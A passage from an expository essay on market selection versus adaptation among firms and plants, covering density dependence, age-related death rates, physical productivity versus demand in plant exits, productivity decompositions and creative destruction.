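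Commercial firms also seem to perform worse as they get older. Loderer and Waelchli (2010), in *Firm Age and Performance*, examined 10,930 listed US companies between 1978 and 2004 and found that profitability relative to their industry declined with age. Costs rose, growth slowed, and companies invested less in research. The researchers attribute this to rigid organisation and managers who pursue their own interests. Yet Daepp and colleagues found that the exit rate of listed companies hardly changes with age. If markets selected strongly on profitability, we would expect older companies to exit more often, unless greater size or larger reserves protected them.

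### Crowding and the density model

The number of competitors also affects death rates. Ecologists call the number of organisations of one kind their density, and they call its effect on founding and death rates density dependence. The American car industry is a well-known case. Carroll (1996), in *Long-Term Evolutionary Change in Organizational Populations*, reports that he and Hannan identified 2,149 producers between 1885 and 1981, along with more than 3,000 attempts that never led to production, or nearly 60% of all attempts.

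The number of car makers grew slowly and erratically at first, then rose quickly, levelled off and fell. More than 1,600 firms that entered between 1900 and 1920 later disappeared, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business. Many other industries, including breweries, banks and typewriter manufacturers, have followed roughly the same pattern.

The density model explains this path with two forces, legitimation and diffuse competition. Legitimation is the process by which people come to take a kind of organisation for granted. When there are only ten car makers, lenders are wary and customers need persuading, so another ten make the business seem much more normal, but another ten make hardly any difference once there are 300. Diffuse competition is the competition among all firms that draw on the same limited pool of customers, workers and money, even if they never deal with each other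 directly. It grows faster as the industry fills up, because the number of pairs of possible rivals rises from 45 with ten firms to 44,850 with 300.

If N is the number of firms, a common form of the model is

foundings per year = a × N^α × exp(−γN²)

death rate = b × exp(−θ₁N + θ₂N²)

where all the coefficients are positive and α is less than one. Foundings peak when N = √(α / 2γ), and the death rate is lowest when N = θ₁ / 2θ₂. The following table uses made-up coefficients that put the peak at 200 firms and the lowest death rate at 250:

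| Firms in the industry | Foundings per year | Death rate | Deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 27.2% | 3 |
| 100 | 28 | 13.5% | 13 |
| 200 | 33 | 9.0% | 18 |
| 300 | 30 | 9.0% | 27 |
| 400 | 22 | 13.5% | 54 |

In this example, the industry grows until it reaches about 310 firms and then stays there. The basic model can therefore explain the rise of the car industry, but not its later fall to a handful of large producers. Carroll and Hannan added that firms founded in a crowded period may be permanently weaker, because they start with fewer resources and in worse positions. The economist Steven Klepper explained such shakeouts by the advantage of size. Large producers can spread the cost of a better production method over more cars, so early entrants that grew large could undercut later ones. Klepper's mechanism is much closer to selection on productivity than anything in the density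 model.

The density model counts every firm equally. When the industry above grows from 300 firms to 400, the death rate rises by half, even though no firm has become worse and customers are no better at telling good firms from bad. Crowding therefore changes the exit rate in the selection differential, but the model does not describe the gap between survivors and exiting firms.

The result also depends on which firms the researchers count. Carroll and Anand Swaminathan counted 200 American breweries in late 1989: 25 mass producers, 71 microbreweries and 104 brewpubs. The economist Victor Tremblay objected that these did not belong in the same market, because Budweiser drinkers would not switch to expensive stouts if its price rose slightly. On his view, a mass producer had 24 rivals rather than 199. Carroll replied that the small breweries were potential competitors, and that leaving firms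 out until they become important biases the results. A rule that excluded car makers producing only ten cars a year would have left out Buick, Olds and Packard in their early years.

Another objection, raised by the sociologist Lynne Zucker in 1989, is that ecologists rarely measured legitimacy and instead inferred it from the number of organisations. The same number then represents both legitimacy and competition, which have opposite effects. Even so, Singh and Lumsden judged the evidence for the predicted rise and fall in foundings to be strong. By 1996 the model was so well established that researchers often included density only as a control variable.

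### Falling death rates when no firm becomes safer

The average death rate among firms can fall with age even when each firm's risk stays the same, so a falling rate doesn't by itself show that firms become safer as they age. Suppose half of all new firms have a constant 20% chance of dying each year and the other half a constant 5% chance. The average death rate starts at 12.5%. After ten years it is 7.3%, because most of the riskier firms have died and they make up only 15% of the survivors. After 20 years it is 5.5%.

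When each firm's own risk is constant, the average changes according to

next year's rate = this year's rate − variance of the firms' rates / (1 − this year's rate)

In the example, the two groups are each 7.5 percentage points from the average, so the variance is 0.005625 and the average death rate falls from 12.5% to 11.9% in the first year. This fall is a selection differential in which the trait is a firm's risk of death. The average falls faster when firms differ more in their risk.

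The same process could account for the 2011 establishments in the data of Prieto and colleagues. Suppose 18% of them were fragile and died at 62% a year, while the rest died at 10% a year at every age:

| Year of life | Actual death rate | Mixture with constant risks |
|---|---|---|
| First | 19.3% | 19.4% |
| Second | 14.3% | 14.4% |
| Third | 12.2% | 12.0% |
| Fourth | 11.5% | 10.8% |
| Fifth | 10.2% | 10.4% |

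The close match doesn't prove that the mixture is real, because the model has three adjustable numbers and only five rates to fit. A model in which every establishment learns and becomes safer could match the same figures. The falling rate is evidence of adaptation if establishments learn, but of sorting if they differ from the start and never change. Even in that second case, the fragile ones may belong to owners who only meant to trade for a year.

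Singh and Lumsden report that Hannan (1988) allowed for unobserved differences between organisations and still found that death rates fell with age. That makes it less likely that mixing explains the whole pattern. But each organisation dies only once, so nobody can observe its individual risk directly, and any such correction has to assume how risks vary across organisations. The ecologists also explain the falling death rate partly by organisations becoming more reliable as their members learn, which is in some tension with their argument that organisations barely adapt.

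### Levinthal's random walk

Daniel Levinthal showed in 1991 that chance alone can make the death rate fall with age, even among firms that start out identical. In his model, a firm's stock of resources goes up and down at random, and the firm dies when the stock runs out.

In a simple version, every firm starts with two units of capital and fails when it has none left. Each year it has a one-in-four chance of gaining a unit and a one-in-four chance of losing one; otherwise its capital stays the same. No firm can fail in the first year. The death rate is 6.3% in the second year and 6.7% in the third, then falls to 3.8% in the tenth and 2.2% in the 20th. The model produces an adolescent peak followed by a long decline, even though every firm has the same chances of gaining or losing capital every year.

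After 20 years, the survivors have 4.3 units of capital on average, so they are much further from failure than a new firm. But they got there by luck, and they are no more likely than a new firm to make a gain next year. Selection has raised their average capital without raising their average skill. *Chance Explanations in the Management Sciences* argues that researchers should pay more attention to random variation as a simple explanation of several patterns they usually attribute to systematic differences.

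Chance could also help to explain why small firms die more often than large ones, which ecologists call the liability of smallness. A small firm is closer to the point at which it can no longer operate, so a run of bad luck that a large firm would survive can close it. Malevergne, Saichev and Sornette (2010), in *Zipf's law and maximum sustainable growth*, model firms that grow or shrink randomly in proportion to their size and exit when they fall below a minimum size. Their model also includes a constant risk of sudden failure at any size, and they give Enron and WorldCom as examples. The model fits evidence they cite that larger firms generally fail less often, but that size seems to make no difference once firms are old enough. A higher death rate among small firms is therefore weak evidence that they are worse run.

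### Measuring adaptation directly

Age patterns alone cannot separate selection from adaptation, so some researchers record what firms do as they age. Yang and Aldrich found that founders' later actions mattered much more for survival than the resources they started with. Start-ups were more likely to last if the founders raised more money, established routines or gained public recognition, for example by registering with the government. Founders invested an average of about $33,000 in the first year and $62,000 afterwards. The results held after the researchers controlled for whether a start-up had revenue and covered its costs.

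This is better evidence of adaptation than a falling death rate, but it doesn't establish causation. Founders who have good reason to expect success are more willing to invest another $50,000 or pay an accountant, so some of the difference may exist because their businesses were already more promising.

Adaptation may also be much harder for some organisations than for others. In a later article in *Management Science*, Levinthal compared organisations whose features depend on one another to different degrees. Tightly coupled organisations, where changing one feature affects how well the others work, often failed when their surroundings changed, and those that survived had usually reorganised successfully. Loosely coupled ones could adapt by changing one part at a time. An airline that has built its fleet, routes and prices around a single hub may thus have to change all three together, while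 a chain of independently run shops can try a new product in one shop. Replacement should matter more among firms like the airline, even if both industries have the same death rate.

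## Testing what exits depend on: productivity, prices, demand or profit

To learn whether the organisations that die are worse than those that survive, researchers need more than death rates by age, size and crowding. They have to measure a trait in every firm or plant and then see which ones close. Economists have mostly measured productivity. The best data come from American plants that make simple goods such as concrete and ice. The plants that closed were only about 2% less productive than those that stayed open, and low demand for a plant's goods predicted closure much better than low productivity did.

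### How widely productivity varies

Plants in the same industry differ a great deal in productivity. Syverson (2012), in *The Sources and Consequences of Productivity Differences*, found that in narrow US manufacturing industries, such as saw blades, the plant at the 90th percentile typically gets almost twice as much output from the same inputs as the plant at the 10th. Output per worker varies even more. Using the 1977 census of manufacturing, Syverson (2004) found that value added per worker or per hour was nearly twice as high at the 75th percentile as at the 25th.

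Such productivity gaps seem hard to reconcile with strong selection. Suppose two plants sell the same product at the same price, but one needs twice the inputs. A price that just covers the efficient plant's costs would cover only half of the other plant's. Both can stay open only if the price is well above the efficient plant's costs or customers have some reason not to switch.

*Product Substitutability and Productivity Dispersion* (Syverson 2003) tested whether the least productive plants are missing from industries where customers can easily switch between producers. If so, productivity in those industries should vary less from plant to plant, and the typical plant should be more productive. US plant data showed both patterns. The spread of productivity within an industry therefore partly reflects how easily less productive plants can survive there.

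A wide productivity spread can also persist under strong selection if new differences appear as fast as exits remove the old ones. *What Determines Productivity?* (Syverson 2010) lists many causes of these differences, including production practices and conditions outside the plant. An owner has little reason to close a plant that is inefficient only because of a bad year. Judging the strength of selection therefore requires a record of which plants closed as well as the spread.

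### Separating efficiency from price

Most firms report how much money they took in but not how many units they sold. Researchers therefore usually work with revenue productivity, the value of sales per unit of input. Imagine a concrete plant that makes 120 cubic yards from a certain bundle of inputs and charges $90 a yard, and another that makes 100 yards from the same bundle and charges $108. Each takes in $10,800, so they have the same revenue productivity, although the first is 20% more efficient. Physical productivity, or units of output per unit of input, distinguishes them:

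log revenue productivity = log physical productivity + log price

In *Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency* (2005; journal version 2008), Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson chose eleven products that the US Census Bureau records in physical units and whose quality varies little between plants: cardboard boxes, white bread, carbon black, coffee, ready-mixed concrete, oak flooring, petrol, block ice, processed ice, hardwood plywood and raw cane sugar. Because quality is similar, the quantities that different plants produce can be compared directly.

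Foster and colleagues used data from the Census Bureau's manufacturing censuses, held every five years from 1977 to 1997. The data contain about 17,700 observations, nearly 70% of them from concrete plants. They left out the smallest plants, typically those with fewer than five employees, and any plant that earned less than half its revenue from the product being studied. They compared each plant with others making the same product in the same year.

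They combined labour hours, capital, materials and energy into one measure of inputs, weighting each by its share of the industry's costs. They measured materials and energy by what the plant spent on them, so a plant that pays more than its competitors for cement looks less efficient, even if it wastes none.

The more efficient plants charged less, with a correlation of −0.54 between physical productivity and price. This makes more sense if low-cost plants pass some of their savings on to customers than if high prices mainly reflect better quality. Because lower prices partly offset higher physical productivity, revenue productivity varies less between plants than physical productivity does.

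### Measuring demand

A plant can also do well because people want to buy from it, perhaps because it is close to a lot of building sites. Foster and colleagues measured this by estimating how sales respond to price:

log quantity sold = constant + b × log price + effects of year and local income + remainder

The remainder, with the effect of local income added back, is their measure of demand. It shows how much more or less a plant sells than others would at the same price.

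An ordinary regression would get b wrong. Popular plants can charge more and still sell a lot, which makes customers look less sensitive to price than they are. Foster and colleagues therefore used only the price differences predicted by physical productivity, assuming that efficient plants charge less because their costs are lower and not because of their popularity. For concrete, they estimated that a 1% higher price reduced sales by 5.9%, compared with 0.8% in the ordinary regression.

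Demand varies widely on this measure. A plant one standard deviation above the average sells about 3.2 times as much as the average plant at the same price. Differences in demand also last longer than differences in physical productivity. Among plants that stayed open, 62% of a difference in demand remained five years later, compared with 31% of a difference in physical productivity.

### Which plants closed

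Over five years, 19.6% of the plants closed, equivalent to an exit rate of 4.3% a year and a half-life of about 16 years. The share ranged from 9.0% for petrol to 27.7% for processed ice. Foster and colleagues estimated how each trait changed a plant's probability of closing before the next census. A coefficient of −0.040 on productivity means that a plant that is 10% more productive is about 0.4 percentage points less likely to close. The last column multiplies each coefficient by the trait's standard deviation.

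| Traits in the regression | Trait | Coefficient | Change in five-year exit probability per standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time | Revenue productivity | −0.063 | −1.4 points |
| One at a time | Physical productivity | −0.040 | −1.0 points |
| One at a time | Price | −0.021 | −0.4 points |
| One at a time | Demand | −0.047 | −5.5 points |
| Productivity and price | Physical productivity | −0.062 | −1.6 points |
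| Productivity and price | Price | −0.069 | −1.2 points |
| Productivity and demand | Physical productivity | −0.034 | −0.9 points |
| Productivity and demand | Demand | −0.047 | −5.5 points |

All of these are statistically significant except price on its own. Foster and colleagues put the effect of demand at three to four times that of physical productivity, but their published coefficients and standard deviations imply a ratio of about six. If the estimates hold across the whole range, a plant at the 90th percentile for physical productivity and the 10th for demand has a 25% chance of closing within five years, compared with 14% for a plant with the opposite combination.

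Weighting plants by revenue barely changes the results, even though petrol then replaces concrete as the dominant product, with 79% of the total. The pattern is therefore unlikely to come from one unusual product.

It is less certain what "demand" represents. Foster and colleagues mention location, remaining differences in quality and local market power as possible sources. A plant that sells more at a given price is usually also bigger. They left size and age out of the regressions because they regard both as results of efficiency and demand. Some of the demand effect may therefore reflect the well-known higher death rate of small organisations.

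### Why revenue data hide both effects

A plant may charge a high price because demand for its product is strong, which helps it survive, or because its costs are high, which makes it more likely to close. Researchers cannot tell these cases apart with revenue data alone.

The published figures show how far the two effects cancel. Plants whose prices are 10% above average are, on average, about 7.8% less physically productive. In the regression that includes both traits, the higher price lowers the exit probability by 0.69 percentage points and the lower productivity raises it by 0.48. The net effect is a reduction of 0.21 points, the same as in the regression with price alone. Price therefore appears almost irrelevant to survival when productivity is left out, and its estimated effect more than triples when productivity is included. For the same reason, the estimated effect of physical productivity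 rises by about half when price is included.

Revenue productivity reflects both a plant's efficiency and its prices. When an efficient plant cuts its price, part of its advantage goes to its customers and doesn't show up in its revenue. Earlier studies that linked revenue productivity to survival therefore understated how much both efficiency and demand affect survival.

They also underrated new plants, which charge less than established ones. With plants weighted by revenue, entrants' prices were 4.4% below those of plants at least 15 years old. The gap was 2.3% five years after a plant first appeared in the census and 1.1% after ten years. With plants weighted equally, entrants sold about 43% less than old plants at the same price, and ten-year-old plants still sold 27% less. These figures suggest that new plants can take well over a decade to win customers from established rivals, a difficulty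 that is part of Stinchcombe's liability of newness.

### A selection differential from real plants

The plants that closed were on average 2.07% less physically productive than those that stayed open. The selection differential is therefore

0.196 × 2.07% = 0.41% over five years, or about 0.08% a year

Allowing for sampling error, the gap could be from about 1% to 3%, so the differential could be between 0.2% and 0.6% over five years. Average productivity in these industries rose by about 5% over the same length of time. In the hypothetical industries at the start, closures of 10% a year and a 5% gap produced a differential of 0.5% a year, six times the real figure.

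The productivity gap between plants that closed and those that survived is tiny compared with the spread between plants. If productivity follows a bell curve, the average plant that closed would rank at about the 47th percentile of survivors. For demand, it would rank at about the 38th. Plants that closed sold 30% less than survivors at the same price, and the differential for demand is about 7% over five years.

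Even the small gain in productivity may not last. If 31% of a productivity difference remains after five years, about 79% carries over each year. At that rate, the earlier formula for inheritance limits the total gain from a differential of 0.08% a year to about 0.4%. That ceiling is probably too low, because random errors in the data make productivity look less persistent than it is. If 95% actually carried over each year, the ceiling would be 1.6%.

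The estimate applies to plants rather than owners. It measures how survival varies with efficiency but doesn't prove that markets select plants for efficiency, because inefficient plants may differ from efficient ones in other ways that affect survival.

### Do more productive firms grow faster?

Selection can also work through growth. In a 2010 journal article, *Corporate performances and market selection. Some comparative evidence*, Bottazzi, Dosi and colleagues tested this on manufacturing firms with at least 20 employees in Italy from 1991 to 2004 and France from 1989 to 2004. They measured productivity as value added per employee, profitability as the gross operating margin divided by sales, and growth as the yearly change in inflation-adjusted sales.

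The differences in productivity were large and growing. In 2004, a firm at the 95th percentile of productivity in an Italian industry produced 3.3 to 8.6 times as much per employee as a firm at the 5th, depending on the industry. In France, the ratio ranged from 2.5 to 13.2.

Bottazzi and colleagues first sorted the firms in each industry into 15 groups by productivity and found that average growth barely differed between the groups. More productive firms had higher profit margins, but firms with higher margins did not grow noticeably faster either.

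They then followed the same firms over time, using regressions that allow each firm its own permanent growth rate. To judge how much a trait matters, they calculated

index = (coefficient × standard deviation of the trait / standard deviation of the outcome)²

| Relationship | Average index, Italy | Average index, France |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity and profit margin, same year | 35% | 42% |
| Productivity and growth, same year | 12% | 13% |
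| Profit margin and growth, same year | 10% | 7% |
| Productivity and growth, averages over four or five years | 4% | 3% |

The index's formula gives a share of all the variation in growth, so the figures in the table seem the right ones to use. They are more favourable to selection than those of Bottazzi and colleagues, who treat the index as a share of only the variation that the whole regression explains. On their reading, productivity accounts for less than 5% of the differences in growth in most industries, and often less than 3%.

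Even these figures are small. An index of 4% corresponds to a correlation of 0.2. If that correlation held across firms, and productivity and growth both followed bell curves, the more productive of two randomly chosen firms would grow faster about 56% of the time.

Two features of the method bias the estimate in opposite directions. Giving each firm its own permanent growth rate removes the lasting differences between firms, which selection is supposed to act on. A firm that was always 20% more productive and always grew two points faster would contribute nothing to the estimate. A large order raises a firm's sales and its output per worker in the same year, so productivity and growth are correlated even if productivity has no effect on growth. The first problem cannot explain the whole result, because the comparison of the 15 groups did not remove permanent differences and still produced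 a flat line.

Changes in productivity did not explain much either. Firms that raised their output per worker the most tended to lose market share. Bottazzi and colleagues accept that restructuring may be responsible, since a firm that closes its worst workshops becomes both smaller and more productive.

In Nelson and Winter's model, efficient firms earn more and therefore grow. The Italian and French data support the link between efficiency and profit, but provide little evidence that higher profits lead to growth. Some owners of productive firms may prefer to take the profits out, and others may have no more customers to sell to.

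### American firms respond less than they used to

US data show a clearer link between productivity and growth. Decker, Haltiwanger and colleagues (2016), in *Declining Business Dynamism*, used a new economy-wide database that tracks firms' revenue and employment, and found that productive firms were more likely to add jobs and unproductive ones to cut them. The link weakened after 2000, most noticeably in high-tech industries (the 14 with the largest shares of scientists, engineers and similar staff).

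This does not necessarily contradict the European results. Decker and colleagues measured growth in jobs rather than sales, and their database includes the small, young firms that are mostly missing from the Italian and French samples. A link can also be clear on average but explain little of why one firm grows and another doesn't.

The decline in job reallocation could have either of two causes. Firms may have become more alike, so that there was less reason for jobs to move between them, or they may respond less to the differences that remain. The selection term in Price's equation has the same two parts. If growth rises in a straight line with productivity, then

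selection term = responsiveness × variance of productivity

where responsiveness is the extra growth that comes with each extra unit of productivity. Take a made-up industry where a firm that is 10% more productive grows one percentage point faster, so that responsiveness is 0.1. With the spread that Foster and colleagues found, the variance is 0.068 and selection raises average productivity by 0.68% a year. If responsiveness halves, the gain falls to 0.34%, although the firms differ as much as before.

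Decker and colleagues report that changes in the shocks to firms' productivity cannot explain the fall in reallocation in manufacturing. Businesses now respond less to these shocks. One possible reason is that hiring, firing or expanding has become more costly or uncertain, so a firm that has become more productive waits longer before hiring. Its weaker competitors then lose fewer customers and staff to it and can stay open longer. Decker and colleagues estimate that the weaker response has substantially reduced productivity growth within industries, though they call their analysis exploratory.

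Lower turnover is not always a bad sign. In retail, national chains replaced many independent shops in the 1980s and 1990s. Chain shops are more productive and more stable, so turnover fell while productivity rose. The high-tech industries are more worrying because their turnover rose until 2000 and then fell, along with the growth of their young firms.

### Could selection be stronger than it looks?

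Errors in measuring productivity seem unlikely to explain why its link to firm growth is weak. Random errors do make the link look weaker than it is. If half the measured variation in productivity were noise, productivity would really explain 8% of growth differences, not the estimated 4%. But averaging over several years should remove much of the noise and strengthen the link, and in the Italian and French data the link became weaker.

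Noise is even less of a problem for the differential of 0.08% a year, which comes from comparing the averages of two large groups, where random errors mostly cancel out. Errors would distort it only if they differed on average between plants about to close and the rest. For example, a plant that is winding down may run half-empty for its last year or two and look inefficient because it is closing. In that case the true gap is smaller than 2%.

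Selection might also work too slowly to show up in yearly data, since a productive firm may need several years to build a new factory or find customers. Bottazzi and colleagues got much the same results when they predicted with earlier years' values of each trait instead of same-year values. Foster and colleagues allowed five years for a plant to close. A longer window would not obviously help, because most of a plant's advantage in physical productivity is gone after five years. Differences in demand fade more slowly, which may be one reason demand predicts closure better. An owner who expects weak demand to last a decade has more reason to close than one who has had a bad year.

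A stronger objection is that selection acts mainly on young firms. In a 1982 model by the economist Boyan Jovanovic, founders learn how good their business is only by running it. The inefficient ones leave the market and the others grow, so most of the selection happens early. If the model is right, Bottazzi and colleagues would miss much of this selection because they leave out firms with fewer than 20 employees. Foster and colleagues included new plants but did not estimate whether productivity matters more for the survival of young plants than of old ones.

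Even strong selection among young firms would have a limited effect on the whole economy. Decker and colleagues report that young firms' share of US employment fell from around 20% to 10% over several decades. If selection raised productivity among young firms by 1% a year and did nothing elsewhere, average productivity across the economy would rise by about 0.1% a year, compared with about 0.2% when young firms employed 20% of workers. Early selection would also mean that owners of established firms have already passed the period when their firms were most likely to close.

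### The price of being inefficient

In the theory behind Foster and colleagues' tests, a plant stays open if its owner can at least break even. A plant with high costs can therefore survive if demand for its product is strong enough, and one with weak demand can survive if its costs are low enough. Survival depends on profit, as Alchian argued, and efficiency matters only as one source of it. The model also predicts that plants can survive with higher costs or weaker demand where customers see products as different or where entering the industry is expensive. The eleven products in the study are among the most interchangeable manufactured goods, so efficiency may affect survival even less in industries where reputation and design matter more.

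The coefficients suggest that a plant 10% less productive than its competitors is 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more likely to exit within five years, a probability of about 20% instead of 19.6%. Its half-life falls from 15.9 years to about 15.4. Selling 30% less at the same price reduces the half-life to about 14.5 years. These figures describe plants that happened to be inefficient or unpopular, and some of them probably survived because they had other strengths, such as a building without a mortgage. An owner who deliberately took on a 10% disadvantage without any such strength could well face a higher risk than these averages.

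## Splitting productivity growth between entrants and incumbents

Among American plants that make concrete, ice and other simple goods, closures raised average productivity by about 0.4% over five years, while overall productivity grew by about 5%, so most of the growth must have had other sources. Plants that stayed open may have improved, the better ones may have grown, or new plants may have been better than the ones they replaced. Economists divide growth among these sources with accounting formulas, which give different results for entrants. In US manufacturing as a whole, entry and exit together account for about a quarter of productivity growth by one formula and about 6% by another.

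### Two formulas and one example

Take an industry with three firms. Over the period, A improves and grows, B shrinks, X exits and a new firm, N, enters.

| Firm | Share, year 1 | Productivity, year 1 | Share, year 2 | Productivity, year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 100 | 0.55 | 104 |
| B | 0.30 | 90 | 0.25 | 90 |
| X | 0.20 | 70 | none | none |
| N | none | none | 0.20 | 95 |
| Weighted average | | 91 | | 98.7 |

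Productivity grows by 7.7 points. Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan (2001) split such a change into five terms in *Aggregate Productivity Growth*. Here p is a firm's productivity, s is its share of the industry, P is the industry average and Δ is the change between the two years. The subscripts 1 and 2 mark the year, and each term is summed over the firms it covers.

| Term | Formula | In the example |
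|---|---|---|
| Within | s₁ × Δp, for survivors | 0.5 × 4 + 0.3 × 0 = 2.0 |
| Between | (p₁ − P₁) × Δs, for survivors | 9 × 0.05 + (−1) × (−0.05) = 0.5 |
| Cross | Δp × Δs, for survivors | 4 × 0.05 + 0 × (−0.05) = 0.2 |
| Entry | s₂ × (p₂ − P₁), for entrants | 0.2 × (95 − 91) = +0.8 |
| Exit | s₁ × (P₁ − p₁), for exiting firms | 0.2 × (91 − 70) = 4.2 |

The within term is the growth that would have occurred if every survivor had improved as it did but kept its old share. The between term is positive when firms that started above the average gain ground, and the cross term is positive when the firms that improve are also the ones that grow. (Economists usually apply the formula to logarithms, so that differences are roughly percentages.)

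N gets credit for +0.8 because its productivity of 95 beats the industry's old average of 91. But A and B have moved on by the time N is in the market, and together they now average 99.6. Without N, the industry's productivity in year 2 would have been 99.6 instead of 98.7. Melitz and Polanec (2015), in *Dynamic Olley-Pakes productivity decomposition with entry and exit*, therefore compare each group with the survivors of the same year:

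| Term | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors | survivors' average in year 2 − their average in year 1 | 99.6 − 96.25 = 3.4 |
| Entry | entrants' share × (entrants' average − survivors' average in year 2) | 0.2 × (95 − 99.6) = −0.9 |
| Exit | exiting firms' share × (survivors' average in year 1 − exiting firms' average) | 0.2 × (96.25 − 70) = 5.25 |

They split the survivors' term again. The unweighted average productivity of A and B rises from 95 to 97, which contributes 2.0. The other 1.4 comes from a rise in the covariance between size and productivity, which measures how much the more productive firms tend to be the larger ones.

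Melitz and Polanec's exit term equals the selection differential when the exiting firms' share of the industry is used as the exit rate. Foster and colleagues' exit term is 0.8 times as large because, like Holm's, it uses an average that includes the exiting firms.

An older formula by Zvi Griliches and Haim Regev compares every firm with the midpoint of the two yearly averages, 94.85, which makes N's contribution almost zero. N's measured contribution to productivity growth can therefore be positive, negative or close to zero, depending on the benchmark.

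Melitz and Polanec defend their choice with a thought experiment. Suppose all firms are identical and their productivity rises by 10%, while a fifth of them close and are replaced by identical newcomers. The turnover has no effect on productivity growth, but Foster and colleagues' formula attributes 2 of the 10 points to entry. Melitz and Polanec's formula attributes none, which is the better answer if the aim is to measure selection. But their formula assumes that the survivors would have improved just as much without entrants. If A went from 100 to 104 only because N was taking its customers, some of the survivors' 3.4 is due to entry, and neither formula can measure that part.

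### Manufacturing

Foster and colleagues used the US Census of Manufactures for 1977 and 1987. Over those ten years, multifactor productivity (output per unit of labour, capital and materials combined) grew by 10.2% in the average industry, and output per hour by 21.3%. In the table, net entry is the sum of the entry and exit terms.

| Source of growth | Multifactor productivity | Multifactor productivity, midpoint benchmark | Output per hour |
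|---|---|---|---|
| Within | 48% | 65% | 77% |
| Between | −8% | 10% | 8% |
| Cross | 34% | not separate | −14% |
| Net entry | 26% | 25% | 29% |

The cross term of 34% is probably too high. If a plant reports too much output in 1987, it seems to have grown and become more productive, even if it did neither. Using midpoints reduces this error, and the within share then rises to 65%. The net entry share hardly changes, so Foster and colleagues regard it as the most robust of their results.

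It is not robust to Melitz and Polanec's objection, though. Plants that later closed produced 22% of output in 1977 and were 4% less productive than the survivors. New plants produced 21% of output in 1987. They were 9% more productive than the survivors had been in 1977, but the survivors had improved by 10% by then. Putting these averages into Melitz and Polanec's formula gives 0.9 percentage points for exit and −0.2 for entry, which together make up about 6% of growth. (The published averages are rounded, so the true figure could be anywhere from 3% to 9%.) For output per hour, the same calculation reduces net entry's share of growth from 29% to 11%.

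An exit term of 0.9 points over ten years is about 0.09% a year, very close to the 0.08% for concrete and the other simple goods, although the wider sample has to use deflated revenue instead of physical units.

Ten-year comparisons also count some adaptation as a contribution of entry. Plants that entered between 1972 and 1977 and survived until 1987 started out 1.7% less productive than established plants and ended up 1.8% more productive, an improvement that Foster and colleagues attribute to learning. If a plant enters in 1979 and becomes more productive through learning by 1987, the formula attributes that gain to entry. Over a single year, new plants have only about 1% of jobs and closing plants about 2%, so studies with yearly data find that net entry contributes little.

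Output per hour in the steel industry grew by about 30% between 1977 and 1987, and growth within existing plants (the within term) accounts for 93% of that. Small mills that melt scrap were taking business from the old integrated works, and many of the old works retooled and cut staff. The average steelworker was at a mill with 7,000 employees in 1980 and at one with 4,000 by 1985.

The split varies a lot across other countries and periods. In the earlier studies that Foster and colleagues review, the within share, which is the part that comes from plants' own improvement, ranges from 23% to 100% of multifactor productivity growth. The business cycle explains part of this variation. Plants become less productive in a slump, partly because machines stand idle, so reallocation accounts for more of the growth that remains.

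Slovenia makes the effect of the benchmark easier to see, because its productivity was growing so fast. Melitz and Polanec followed its manufacturing firms from 1995 to 2000, after the country had freed prices, opened markets to new firms and privatised state companies. Output per worker rose by 50.3 log points (hundredths of a natural logarithm):

| Contribution to growth in output per worker | Foster and colleagues' formula | Griliches and Regev's formula | Melitz and Polanec's formula |
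|---|---|---|---|
| Surviving firms | 34.5 | 34.7 | 44.9 |
| Entry | +9.9 | +4.1 | −2.3 |
| Exit | 6.0 | 11.6 | 7.7 |

Slovenian entrants were less productive than survivors in every year of the study, but two of the three formulas give them a positive contribution to productivity growth. In one formula, survivors contributed 44.9 points, of which about 12 came from the more productive firms growing faster than the rest, roughly three times as much as in the other two formulas. Selection through growth was therefore stronger than selection through exit as Slovenia moved away from state planning.

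The exit term of 7.7 points, about 1.5 a year, is large by American standards. But it falls to −0.4 points when Melitz and Polanec measure productivity per unit of labour and capital combined and weight firms by value added. On this broader measure, the firms that closed were no less productive than the rest. They produced little per worker, perhaps because their owners lacked capital for machinery more than they lacked skill.

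### Repair shops and retail

The split looks very different in services. Foster and colleagues also studied American car repair shops, where output per worker grew by only 2.4% between 1987 and 1992. Net entry contributed 2.7 percentage points, more than the total increase, and the surviving shops became slightly less productive. The shops that closed during those five years had employed 32% of the industry's workers and were 16% less productive than those that stayed open. New shops were 7% less productive than the survivors, but much more productive than the shops they replaced.

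The choice of formula makes little difference to the total here. Melitz and Polanec's version attributes about +5.1 points to exit and −2.7 to entry. Together these again account for all of the growth, because the survivors' productivity did not change. Foster and colleagues call these results exploratory. The period includes a recession. Most repair shops also have fewer than ten employees, so the results are weak evidence about large companies.

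The result is almost as extreme in retail, a much bigger industry. In *The Link Between Aggregate and Micro Productivity Growth*, Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan attribute virtually all of the sector's productivity growth in the 1990s to new establishments displacing much less productive ones that closed. The published version, *Market Selection, Reallocation, and Restructuring in the U.S. Retail Trade Sector* (2006), finds that the most important change was large national chains opening new outlets while independent shops closed.

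The entrants were therefore often new outlets of old firms, and would appear in firm-level data as growth by incumbents. Much of the business that moved between establishments stayed within the same firm, as chains shifted it from one of their stores to another. Even so, retail comes closest to the popular picture of selection, since thousands of shopkeepers lost their businesses to more productive rivals.

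### The theory of growth by replacement

The economist Joseph Schumpeter introduced the term creative destruction in the 1940s. Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt built a mathematical model of the idea in 1992, which earned them a share of the 2025 Nobel prize in economics. Klenow (2025), in *Sustained growth through creative destruction*, credits them with turning a metaphor into a rigorous framework.

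In their model, whoever invents a better product has a monopoly until someone else improves on it. Let the monopoly earn a profit of π a year, let r be the interest rate and let d be the yearly chance that a better product arrives. In a simple form of the model, the monopoly is worth

value = π / (r + d)

At an interest rate of 5%, an invention that earns a profit of $1 million a year is worth $20 million if no one ever replaces it, but only $6.7 million if the chance of replacement is 10% a year. Faster replacement therefore makes each invention worth less to its inventor, which discourages the research that drives replacement.

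The resulting growth can be slower or faster than is best for society. Later inventors build on earlier ideas without paying for them, so companies do less research than they should. But an inventor also counts all of the new monopoly's profit as a gain, although much of it is taken from the previous monopolist. This effect, called business stealing, can lead to too much research.

In the basic model, incumbents do no research because the profit from a better product would partly replace profit they already earn, whereas an outsider would gain all of it. Each improvement therefore replaces the current monopolist with a new owner. If the real economy worked this way, all productivity growth would come from selection among owners, and owners could not save themselves by adapting. The prize recognises the framework but does not establish how much growth actually happens this way.

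### What job flows reveal about innovation

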